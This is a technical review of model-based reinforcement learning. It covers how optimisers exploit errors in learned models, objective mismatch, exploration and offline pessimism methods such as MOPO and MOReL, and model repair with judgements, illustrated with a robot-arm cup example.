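A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the possible return grows too. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the largest possible return, the same limit gives a safe horizon of about 1 + 0.11/δ:

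| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The formula is exact for the worst case. Suppose a firm grip never drops the cup and a loose grip has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step, but the model swaps these chances. At an effective horizon of 11, the firm grip is actually worth 11 and the loose grip 10, but the model reverses these values.

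Most errors do less damage than this. In a three-state example with an effective horizon of 10, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared one set of dynamics with two others found by random search. The first of these differed from the original set by δ = 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66, compared with a limit of 8.79. The second had a smaller error, 0.64, but a much larger reversal of 4.35. The size of an error is therefore a poor predictor of the damage it does, unless the error is small enough for the guarantee to apply.

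### Will an optimiser reach a reversed pair?

The theorem shows that reversed pairs exist, but an optimiser may never reach one that matters. Suppose the real return is 1 − (x − 1)², where x is the grip force, and the model gives 1 − (x − 1.1)². Any two forces between 1 and 1.1 are a reversed pair, so the model is exploitable. But an optimiser that starts at 0 and climbs to the model's best force, 1.1, raises the real return from 0 to 0.99, only 0.01 below the maximum. The danger is greater if the model also has a false peak elsewhere that is higher than the true one.

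Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested how well a learned model ranks policies for two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. For each robot, they trained 45 policies with three model-free methods and compared the policies' returns over 500 steps in the learned model and in the simulator. The rank correlations were 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so the model put about 2% of the cheetah policy pairs and about 10% of the walker pairs in the wrong order.

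The rankings were more accurate than the scores because errors shared by two policies cancel when the policies are compared. The simulation lemma does not account for this cancellation because it bounds each policy's error separately.

Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies per robot for another 500 gradient steps inside the model, without updating the model itself. The average real return fell by 22 for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, about 30% and 20% of the gap between the best and worst of the original 45 policies. The return predicted by the model didn't rise on average either, so the policies weren't simply learning to score highly in the model. A model can therefore rank existing policies well and still make them worse when they are trained further in it.

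Checking whether a model meets the conditions for a safe horizon is also hard, because δ is the largest error over all states and actions. Training reduces the average error on recorded steps, which can be tiny even when the model is badly wrong about something rare. Suppose the model predicts that a certain movement never drops the cup. To show with 95% confidence that the real chance of a drop is below 1%, the arm needs about 300 tries without a drop. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. With 1,000 states and ten actions, checking every combination to the 1% level would take three million real trials, far more than the model was meant to save.

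### Objective mismatch

A team that can't measure the worst error will usually pick the model with the lowest average error. But a model trained to predict more accurately does not necessarily lead the planner to more reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, and planned with each one using PETS. When they measured accuracy on recordings of expert behaviour, more accurate models tended to yield more reward, with many exceptions. When they measured it on data from the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

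They also deliberately damaged a good model. Planning with it had earned a reward of 176 on the pole task. They changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making its predictions worse on the recorded data. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy rose slightly. As with reversed pairs, this shows that a model can predict the recorded data well and still lead to a low reward, though ordinary training might seldom produce one.

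Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled which parts of the state their models got wrong. In their grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state also includes irrelevant details, such as a colour and the positions of moving distractors. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one that was wrong only about irrelevant details, and 37% of the time with the one whose errors were mostly about the agent, the key and the door. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant variables.

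Wang and colleagues knew which variables were relevant because they had built the task. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model, the results were poor. Relevance also changed with the task: in a second version, the colour determined which of two goals was safe, so an error that had been harmless became serious. Likewise, a robot arm's model may be good enough for lifting cups but wrong about something that matters for pouring from them.

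The mismatch also affects larger world models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel, which predicts compressed image features, on a task of moving between two rooms. Versions with better one-step predictions planned better for nearby goals, but the version with the lowest one-step error planned worst for distant ones. The cause was unclear, because there were only three versions and they also differed in how much history they used. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a follow-up, attributes the failures to how the planner scored its plans. Planning had reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away, and by the follow-up's account the model already contained the information needed to do better.

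The same issue arises with video models when researchers judge them by how realistic their output looks, according to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026). A sharp video can still show a robot's gripper closing on a handle that the real gripper would miss.

### Value equivalence

One reply to objective mismatch is to train the model only on what planning needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the update that planners use to estimate values. For a policy π and a value estimate v, the new value of state s is the average of

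r + γ·v(s′)

over the actions that π takes in s and the next states s′ that follow. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value estimates if they give the same update in every state for every combination of the two.

Suppose an action leads with equal chances to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, while the model predicts a third state worth 5. The model predicts the wrong state but still gives the correct value update, because the expected value is 5 in both cases. If the planner later revises the third state's value to 2 and keeps the other two, the same model gives the wrong update. Each additional value estimate or policy for which the model must give correct updates rules out more models, and with enough of them only the true dynamics remain.

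Until then, a model can be wrong in many ways. With 100 states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. If the model must give correct updates for every policy but for only ten value estimates, up to 36,000 of those numbers can remain free. A small network can therefore use its capacity on the few combinations of these probabilities that affect planning.

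Grimm and colleagues collected data with random actions, fitted models of limited size and planned with them. On two small grid tasks and the pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state. The advantage was largest for the smallest models. MuZero, which predicts only the quantities used in planning, can be understood as using the same principle.

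Exact value equivalence would also avoid the theorem on reversed rankings. If a model gives the right updates for every policy and every value estimate that arises in planning, it also gives every policy its true return, so it is equivalent to the real dynamics and can't be exploited. But a team has to choose which value estimates to match before it knows which ones the optimiser will produce, and a model fitted to limited data matches even the chosen ones only approximately. With an approximate match, the model can again rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order.

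Even so, changing the training objective may be the best way to improve models. Lobel and Parr's limit can't be tightened without further assumptions, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how models learn. A better objective still needs data from the states that matter, because a model trained for value equivalence also has to extrapolate beyond its logged data.

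## Does collecting fresh real data correct the errors?

Fresh real data usually correct errors that make a policy look too good, because the optimiser picks that policy and a real trial then shows how well it performs. They do not reliably correct errors that make a policy look too bad, because the optimiser never picks that policy for a trial. Deliberate exploration can find such policies, but it takes extra real trials, some of which will fail.

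### Errors that correct themselves

In the earlier example, a team had 90 ordinary policies, each worth 0, and ten reckless ones, each worth −2, which the model scored very inaccurately. With real tests, the team can try the highest-scoring policy, replace its score with the real result and move on to the next. On average, about two reckless policies score higher than the best ordinary one, so the team will see about two real failures before it reaches an ordinary policy. Refitting the model after each test may reduce that number, because one failure can lower the scores of similar policies.

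New data can't correct a model that is fitted only once. Ross and Bagnell (2012) show in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that refitting makes the policy's tendency to visit regions the model overrates useful, because the policy collects data where the model's errors affect the choice of action.

### Options the optimiser never tries again

Suppose the robot arm can reach the cup's handle from above, which works 50% of the time, or from the side, which works 80% of the time. It tries each route twice, then always takes whichever route has the higher recorded success rate.

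If the route from above happens to work both times, its recorded success rate starts at 100%. As the arm keeps using it, the rate falls towards 50%, and the arm switches to the side route if that has the better record. But if the side route fails both times and the route from above works at least once, the side route's recorded rate is 0 and the other's stays above 0, so the arm never tries the side route again. This happens 3% of the time. More data can't correct the mistake, because all of it comes from the route from above.

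Taking a random action now and then would solve this small problem, but it works badly when success needs a long sequence of correct actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment like a combination lock. In each state, one action leads to the next state, all the others lead back to the start, and the reward is at the end. With 20 states and two actions, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. If each action always has the same effect, an agent that remembers what it has tried and seeks out untried actions needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure rules out one of the 20 wrong actions.

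### Deliberate optimism

E3, the algorithm for which Kearns and Singh proved their simulation lemma, chooses explicitly between exploring and exploiting. The agent explores while it can still learn efficiently about unfamiliar states. Once it can't, the best policy in its model is close to the best in reality, so the agent follows that policy.

In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent chooses implicitly between exploring and exploiting. Its model contains an imaginary state that pays the largest possible reward forever, and every action the agent has not tried often enough leads there. The agent follows the best policy in this model. If that policy uses only well-tried actions, the model predicts its return accurately, and the return must be close to the best possible because the model assigns the largest possible reward to everything else. Otherwise, the policy is likely to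 lead the agent to try an action it has little data on, which produces useful data.

In the two-route example, the arm could treat each route as certain to work until it had tried that route 20 times. The chance that the side route's observed success rate would then be below 50% is less than 0.1%.

The formal guarantee is as impractical as Kearns and Singh's. For 100 states, a 20-step horizon and an allowed error of 5% of the largest reward, it requires trying each action in each state about 4 × 10¹⁵ times.

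### Mixing exploratory data with the policy's own

A team that already has some idea which states good policies visit, for example from an expert's demonstrations, does not need to explore everything. Ross and Bagnell analysed a version of the basic loop that uses this knowledge. In each round, half of the new data come from an exploratory source, such as states and actions close to the expert's, and half come from running the current policy.

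They proved a guarantee for the best policy π found in any round. If rewards span a range of 1 and h is the effective horizon, then for any other policy π′,

J(π, p) ≥ J(π′, p) − e_plan − c·γh²·(e_model + e_regret)

Here e_plan is how far, on average, the planner's policies fell short of π′ in the models. The number c measures how well the exploratory data cover π′. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π′ takes that action in that state to how often the data do. The term e_model is the average prediction error of the best available model on all the collected data, and e_regret is the extra error of the models the loop used. With a suitable fitting method, e_regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

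With γ = 0.95, c = 5, e_model = 0.001 and the other errors at zero, the policy is within 1.9 of π′, out of a possible 20. For a model fitted once to exploratory data, the corresponding bound replaces c with the average of c and the same ratio for the learned policy. If a situation is 1,000 times more common in the learned policy's runs than in the data, the bound is about 190, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 20. Refitting avoids this because half of each round's data come from the current policy, so no situation can be more than twice as common in that policy's runs as in the round's data.

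The exploratory half of the data is also needed. If it becomes a small share, fitting can reduce the model's accuracy on exploratory data to predict the current policy's runs slightly better, and the loop may settle on a poor policy.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The loop learned to hover well with each of three sources of exploratory data, while fitting the model once worked well with only one. An earlier method that refitted the model but used the expert only in the first round improved for a while and then stopped improving. The loop also found a good controller in a test where a delay in the controls meant that no model of the kind they used could be exactly right.

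The guarantee does not cover the last policy, although in these experiments the last policy often did as well as the best one. Finding out which policy is best takes more real trials.

### How fast the policy and the model should change

*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) describes the loop as a game between one player who chooses the policy to maximise its return in the model and another who chooses the model to minimise prediction error on real data from that policy. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, so the model predicts the policy's return accurately and no other policy scores higher in the model.

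The policy may still be far from the best one in reality. Their bound on the shortfall includes a term for how much the states the best policy would visit in the model differ from those it would visit in reality, and better predictions of the current policy do not reduce that term. The arm that always reaches from above is at such an equilibrium, with a model that is accurate for the route it takes but wrong about the one it avoids.

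Whether and how quickly the loop reaches an equilibrium depends on how much each player changes per round. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four combinations on simulated robot tasks, including turning a valve-like object and moving a pen in a 24-jointed hand.

| Change in policy per round | Change in model per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Learned eventually, but much more slowly |
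| Large | Large | No consistent progress |
| Small | Large | Stable and fastest |
| Large | Small | Stable and fast |

The two successful versions fully update either the model or the policy in each round and change the other slowly. In one, the model fits the latest data closely and the policy takes a small step. In the other, which includes Ross and Bagnell's loop, the policy is optimised fully and the model changes gradually because it also trains on all the old data. If both change slowly, the policy makes little use of each improved model. If both change a lot, the new policy moves far from the data used to train the model, while the new model fits only the previous policy's data.

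Which version is better depends on what is likely to change. When Rajeswaran and colleagues changed a simulated arm's forearm length during training, the version with the fast-changing model recovered sooner because it did not keep training on data from the old arm. The version with the slow-changing model recovered sooner when they moved the targets instead, because its model was accurate over a wider range of movements.

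### Letting real results set the step size

*Trust-region* methods adjust the size of the step automatically. They search the model only within a certain distance of the current candidate, test the most promising new candidate for real, and calculate

ρ = actual gain / predicted gain

If the model predicts a gain of 10 and the real gain is 2, the ratio of real to predicted gain, ρ, is 0.2. The model is unreliable at this distance, so the method shrinks the trust region. If the real gain is 9, ρ is 0.9 and the method enlarges the region. *A simple and practical adaptive trust-region method* (2024) describes this as the classical rule, and *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) applies the same check to a surrogate fitted to data. If the real gain falls too far short of the prediction, the method rejects the candidate and tries again closer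 to the current one.

The user decides which ratios count as good or bad. The method decides separately whether to keep the new candidate and whether to resize the region, so it can keep the gain of 2 and still shrink the region.

A good rule for resizing the trust region does not make up for a bad model. In *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms*, Rieussec and Bastin (2026) combined different resizing rules with four ways of modelling the objective's curvature. The choice of model explained 96.5% of the variation in the results, and the choice of rule 1.6%.

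On a physical robot, measuring the ratio can also take many runs. If a policy's return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, ten runs each of the old and new policies measure the gain with a standard error of about 9, which is too imprecise to tell a gain of 2 from a gain of 9. Reducing the standard error to 1 takes 800 runs of each policy.

### Choosing where to spend each real trial

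A trust region keeps the search near the current candidate, so it can miss a better one further away. Bayesian optimisation searches the whole space and chooses each real test by weighing the predicted value against the uncertainty. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes a basic loop that uses a Gaussian process as the learned model. In each round, the program scores every possible next test and runs the one with the highest score.

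The most common score is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the model predicts a value μ with standard deviation σ, and the best result so far is b, then

EI = (μ − b)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ is its density. Suppose the best result so far is 10. A candidate with a predicted value of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.54. One with a predicted value of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the method tests it first. A method that used only predicted values would never test this second candidate, since its predicted value is below the best result so far.

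If real tests have no noise, Bayesian optimisation can return the best candidate it has tested, so the final choice does not rely on the model's score. But according to Frazier, the method suits problems with up to about 20 adjustable numbers and a budget of at most a few hundred tests. It could tune a handful of controller settings for the arm, but a neural-network policy has far too many parameters.

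For larger policies, researchers can measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several models differ, then send the agent to collect data where they differ most. But many uncertain situations are irrelevant to the task. If a robot arm is learning to lift cups, the models may make very different predictions about what happens after it throws a cup across the room, but learning about this won't help it lift cups.

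*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RECON, a method that collects data on states that are both uncertain and *recoverable*. The agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. Its main policy avoids uncertain states, so it gathers little data on what to do after a small mistake. A second policy, the explorer, gathers that data. The training program uses the world model to predict where the explorer would end up, then simulates the main policy from there for a few steps and checks whether its behaviour becomes similar to the expert's again. The more likely this return seems, the larger the explorer's bonus for uncertainty. The explorer acts for 150 steps of a 500-step run, in 15 short bursts, and is discarded after training.

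Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method that has the same kind of cautious policy but no explorer, on eight simulated tasks. RECON raised the success rate from 41% to 100% on a maze task and from 30% to 70% on closing a tap, and it raised a walking robot's average return from 421 to 594. The differences on the other five tasks were small, and RECON did slightly worse on one of them. Final performance was worse when the explorer sought uncertainty without regard to recoverability, most clearly on the maze and walking tasks.

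These averages come from only three training runs per task. RECON also judges whether a state is recoverable using the same world model it is meant to improve, so it may send a real robot into a state from which the robot cannot recover.

### Errors that fresh data cannot fix

An agent can learn from a mistake only if it can carry on afterwards. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results mainly interesting for environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can return and try something else. A robot that has driven off a cliff can't do this. Kearns and Singh note that, with discounted rewards, later success can't make up for poor early returns. They therefore guarantee only that the agent ends up with a policy that is nearly optimal from the state it has reached, which could be one it can't recover from. An optimistic agent is particularly likely to reach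 such a state, because it treats every untried action as the best one possible.

Sometimes no available model can match the real environment, however much data the team collects. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee is that, even then, either the loop finds a good policy or no available model fits the collected data well. In the second case, the team needs a different kind of model.

Objective mismatch can also persist however much fresh data is collected. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with only two candidate models. The first is wrong only in the state where the choice of action determines whether the agent incurs a large penalty, and the second is wrong everywhere except that state. Ordinary fitting selects the first because it has the lower prediction error, so the policy keeps choosing the action that incurs the penalty. The paper's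 remedy, which resembles value equivalence, would select the second model.

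## What can be done when no new real data can be collected?

With a fixed dataset, the team can't test a policy in real trials, so it discovers that the model overestimated the policy's performance only once the policy is in use. To reduce this risk, the team can keep the optimiser away from behaviour that the model predicts unreliably, or improve the model with information that doesn't come from real trials.

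The more common approach, called *pessimism*, is to keep the optimiser away from unfamiliar actions. It treats them as bad, the reverse of R-max's optimism, because no trial will correct a wrong guess.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, optimised policies without this restraint for four simulated robots, using models fitted to a million recorded steps each. At first the policies did about as well as those of some earlier offline methods, but on three of the robots their real performance fell quickly after a few hundred updates. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but a team without real trials can't tell when it begins.

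### Penalising doubtful predictions

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every reward the model predicts:

penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy then trains on short imagined rollouts, as in MBPO, but with the penalised rewards.

If λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return can't exceed its real return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than the effective horizon h. When the model puts a share u of the probability on the wrong next states, the expected value of the next state is off by at most h·u, or γh·u after discounting. Setting λ = γh makes each penalty at least as large as this error, provided that u is never smaller than the model's actual error. With γ = 0.95, λ is 19. A 1% model error then lowers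 the reward by 0.19 per step, and an error above about 5% produces a penalty larger than the maximum reward.

Yu and colleagues prove that the policy π with the highest penalised return satisfies

J(π, p) ≥ J(π′, p) − 2λU(π′)

for every other policy π′, where U(π′) is the discounted sum of u along the rollouts of π′ in the model. The model should be fairly accurate for the policy that collected the data. If its error there averages 0.25% per step, U is 0.05, and the new policy can be at most 1.9 worse than the old one, out of a possible 20.

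In practice, nobody has a u that is certain to cover the error. Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicted for the next state and reward. They acknowledged that this choice has no theoretical guarantee and left λ for the user to choose.

D4RL is a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO had the best score on all three datasets that recorded a policy's training from the start up to a set level of performance. It could also learn behaviour that the recordings didn't contain. From recordings of a cheetah robot running, it learned to jump while running and earned a total reward of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for MBPO without a penalty. But on a D4RL hopper dataset that included expert runs, MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and plain imitation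 of the data 112.

### Stopping at unknown states

MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues' method, divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown. An unknown combination sends the agent to an imaginary state called HALT, where it collects a large negative reward forever. MOReL trains four networks and treats a combination as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states without ending the rollout.

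MOReL's guarantee depends on when the best policy would first do something unknown. With unlimited data and exact planning, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

2hR·E[γᵀ]

where R is the largest size of a reward and T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −20 to 20. The limit is 24 if T is 10, 3.1 if T is 50 and 0.24 if T is 100. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. If the records don't show what the best policy would encounter, no algorithm can make up for it.

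MOReL's results depended heavily on the quality of the recorded behaviour. On a simulated two-legged walker, it achieved a return of 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,290 with the same amount of data from an untrained one. Its average score over 12 D4RL datasets was 64, compared with 37 for MOPO and 55 for CQL, a model-free method. During training, the policy's return in the pessimistic model never rose far above its real return.

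*COMBO* (2021) directly lowers the value estimates for states and actions outside the data. It does not estimate uncertainty, which it describes as hard to do reliably with neural networks. It guarantees "safe policy improvement", which roughly means that the new policy is unlikely to be much worse than the one that collected the data. COMBO had the best results on three tasks that required behaviour missing from the data.

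Later methods still use these ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it reaches an unreliable region, which is equivalent to MOReL's HALT state with a reward of 0. This discourages the policy from entering such regions only if continuing would have brought positive reward. If the robot arm loses a point for every step until it lifts the cup, ending the rollout can look better than continuing because it avoids further losses.

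### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose each plan's score is its predicted return minus λ times the uncertainty of that prediction. A model predicts a return of 10 for plan A, with an uncertainty of 1, and a return of 14 for plan B, with an uncertainty of 6. With λ = 1, A scores 9 and B scores 8, so A is preferred. With λ = 0.5, A scores 9.5 and B scores 11, so B is preferred. The two plans score equally at λ = 0.8.

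If the uncertainties are firm limits on the error, A is worth between 9 and 11 and B between 8 and 20. Setting λ to 1 selects A, which has the better worst case, but gives up 11 if A turns out to be worth 9 and B 20. If the uncertainties are only half the size of the true errors, λ must be 2 to provide the same caution. A few real trials of each plan would settle the matter, but the team can't run them.

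Researchers who publish benchmark results can usually test their policies in the true environment. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, chose two settings for each dataset this way, and they note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare with theirs. *COMBO* lists choosing settings offline as an open problem. Published scores therefore show how well a method can perform after someone has used real trials to find good settings, and a team that has only logged data should expect worse results.

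### Does disagreement track the model's error?

Most of these methods now measure uncertainty by how much the networks in an ensemble disagree, which is a reasonable guide to errors caused by a lack of data. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on plays of only one arm of a two-armed slot machine, and the networks' disagreement was about ten times as large for the other arm. Disagreement also correlated with prediction error in models of simulated robots.

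But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. In the earlier example of wet and dry cups, every network would learn the same average success rate for each step, so more data would only bring the networks into closer agreement on a wrong answer.

A small ensemble can also agree by chance. Suppose five networks predict a number with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of their five predictions will be below one third about 2% of the time. This will rarely affect a plan picked at random, but an optimiser that compares 1,000 equally uncertain plans will find about 20 whose penalty is less than a third of what it should be, so the optimiser's curse applies to penalised scores as well. With 100 networks, agreement this close would almost never happen by chance.

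MOPO's original measure, the standard deviation that a network predicts, has a different weakness. It mainly estimates randomness in the environment, and a network can predict little randomness even in a situation it has never seen. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this measure and Lu and colleagues tested others within MOPO in 2022.

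### Failure with a perfect model

If penalties work by protecting the policy from model errors, a method should need them less as its model improves. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. Every prediction was then exact, so every uncertainty penalty was zero. They compared MOBILE, a leading penalty method, with their own method, RAVL. These are the average scores over nine D4RL datasets:

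| Method | Learned model | Exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 96.7 | 38.5 |
| RAVL | 93.8 | 96.0 |

MOBILE's average fell from 98 to 8 on the two-legged walker, but only from 85 to 76 on the half-cheetah. Without its penalty, MOBILE is the same as any other method of this type, so the result also applies to MOPO.

Short rollouts can cause the program to overestimate values. Suppose an agent moves along a line in steps of length 1, the records cover positions 0 to 10, and each rollout lasts five steps. The agent can reach position 15 only on the last step of a rollout, so no rollout continues from there. The program uses the value of position 15 to update the value of position 14, but never updates the value of 15 directly. If that value starts too high, the error spreads back along the line and the policy learns to head for 15. Because one neural network estimates all the values, raising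 the estimate for 14 can also raise the estimate for 15, which then raises the estimate for 14 again, and both can grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The border squares in Borderworld did similar damage, but they were states that the model predicted and the agent could never actually visit. Position 15 is a real state, and the model correctly predicts how to reach it.

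In a small environment with exact dynamics, correcting the values of edge-of-reach states was enough to restore learning, although these were only 0.4% of the states in training. On the walker, false rewards would have had to be about 100 million to explain the inflated value estimates, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones.

The penalties had apparently been solving a problem their designers hadn't noticed. Uncertainty tends to be highest far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalising uncertainty also kept the policy away from those states. RAVL drops the penalty on the model's predictions and instead trains several value networks, using the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The estimates differ most for states whose values the networks have never updated, so those states get low values.

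Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models on these benchmarks are very accurate, so their study doesn't show that model errors are harmless in general. A team with a poor model of its robot arm may need to be cautious about both the model's predictions and the value estimates.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

If the overestimates come from the value estimate at the end of a short rollout, longer rollouts should reduce them. With γ = 0.99, that estimate is discounted to 95% of its size after 5 steps and to 8% after 256.

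Ni and colleagues built a method called NEUBAY around this idea. It trains 100 networks and treats each as a guess about the real environment. A single network generates each rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can work out from recent events which kind of environment it is in. It is trained to maximise its average return over all the guesses, with no penalty for uncertainty. A rollout stops early only if the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Rollouts routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps.

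The slot machine shows what such a policy can gain. Suppose the familiar arm pays out half the time. A strongly pessimistic agent always plays it and wins about 50 of 100 plays. Another agent tries the unfamiliar arm for the first ten plays, then keeps to whichever arm seems better. If the unfamiliar arm pays out 20% of the time, this agent wins about 3 fewer plays than the pessimistic one. If it pays out 80% of the time, the agent wins about 30 more. However, the ten trial plays happen in the real environment after training, so they are a small amount of new real data. That is acceptable when a bad play does little harm, but not when it could be disastrous, as when testing whether a cliff edge will hold.

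On 12 D4RL datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, 70.3 for MOPO and 66.8 for COMBO. These scores are on a later version of the datasets than the one used for MOPO's first results. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at a stricter limit, the level of disagreement that 90% of the recorded steps fall below, NEUBAY's average dropped to 22.5. Its value estimates in these failed runs were far too high, which supports Sims and colleagues' explanation. Janner and colleagues had found that long rollouts did harm, but their rollouts had a fixed length and continued however unreliable the model became.

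NEUBAY did well on low-quality data and on data with moderately broad coverage, but it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. It averaged 28.8 on tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, compared with 64.9 for the best other model-based method.

Ni and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to NEUBAY. A small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. So short rollouts explain many of the failures that researchers had blamed on model error, but pessimism is still needed on some datasets, and nobody can reliably tell which ones without real trials.

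### Repairing the model with judgements

People often know things about an environment that the records don't show, such as that an agent in a maze shouldn't pass through a wall. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this kind of knowledge to correct the model. A judge compares two imagined transitions and picks the one that looks more physically realistic. The judge has to choose by realism because a judge who chose by success might favour a transition in which the agent reaches the goal through a wall.

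If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, its implied chance that the judge will pick the first is

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to bumping into it. This implies a 75% chance, or 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), that the judge will pick passing through. When the judge picks bumping instead, training lowers the probability of passing through relative to that of bumping.

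A single judgement carries little information. To learn a model from nothing, the basic method needed about a million labels to reach an accuracy comparable to that of 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a model that has already learned from data, and it asks mostly about states where an ensemble disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes with 1,600 labels, measuring the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly:

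| Maze size | Before repair | Labels on randomly chosen states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

The choice of what to label can also determine whether labels help. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen states made the model's error 14% larger, apparently because the model got worse at predictions it had previously made correctly. The same number of labels with RENEW made the error 32% smaller.

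A program, rather than people, produced the labels in these tests by comparing each transition with the true dynamics. Human judges would make mistakes. The maze results measure the repaired model's predictions, not the real returns of policies trained in it. About 5% of transitions in the largest maze were still wrong, and an optimiser may need only one remaining hole in a wall to exploit the model. For the robot arm, a person could reject a cup that floats, but probably couldn't tell that the gripper would miss the handle by a millimetre.

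### Designing molecules and materials

The same difficulty arises when there is no sequence of actions. A chemist with a table of tested molecules can fit a surrogate that predicts a molecule's score from its structure, then search for the structure with the highest prediction. Errors can't compound because there are no rollouts, but the search still moves towards molecules unlike any in the table.

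Researchers usually compare methods for this problem on Design-Bench, a set of tasks from 2022. The tasks include choosing the body shapes of two simulated robots, finding superconducting materials, and finding short DNA sequences that bind to a particular protein. Each method is given only poorly performing designs and proposes 128 new ones. The reported score is that of the best proposal, scaled so that 1 is the highest score in the full data. A method can therefore do well even if its other 127 proposals are useless, so a good score is of little use to a chemist who can make only one. On the superconductor task, the "true" score itself comes from a fitted model.

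Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply pessimism to design. While fitting the surrogate, the program searches for designs outside the data that the surrogate scores highly, and trains the surrogate to score them lower. *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) instead fits Gaussian processes with various settings to the data, which gives many invented functions that resemble the true one. It then collects low- and high-scoring designs from each function and trains a generator to turn the low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones.

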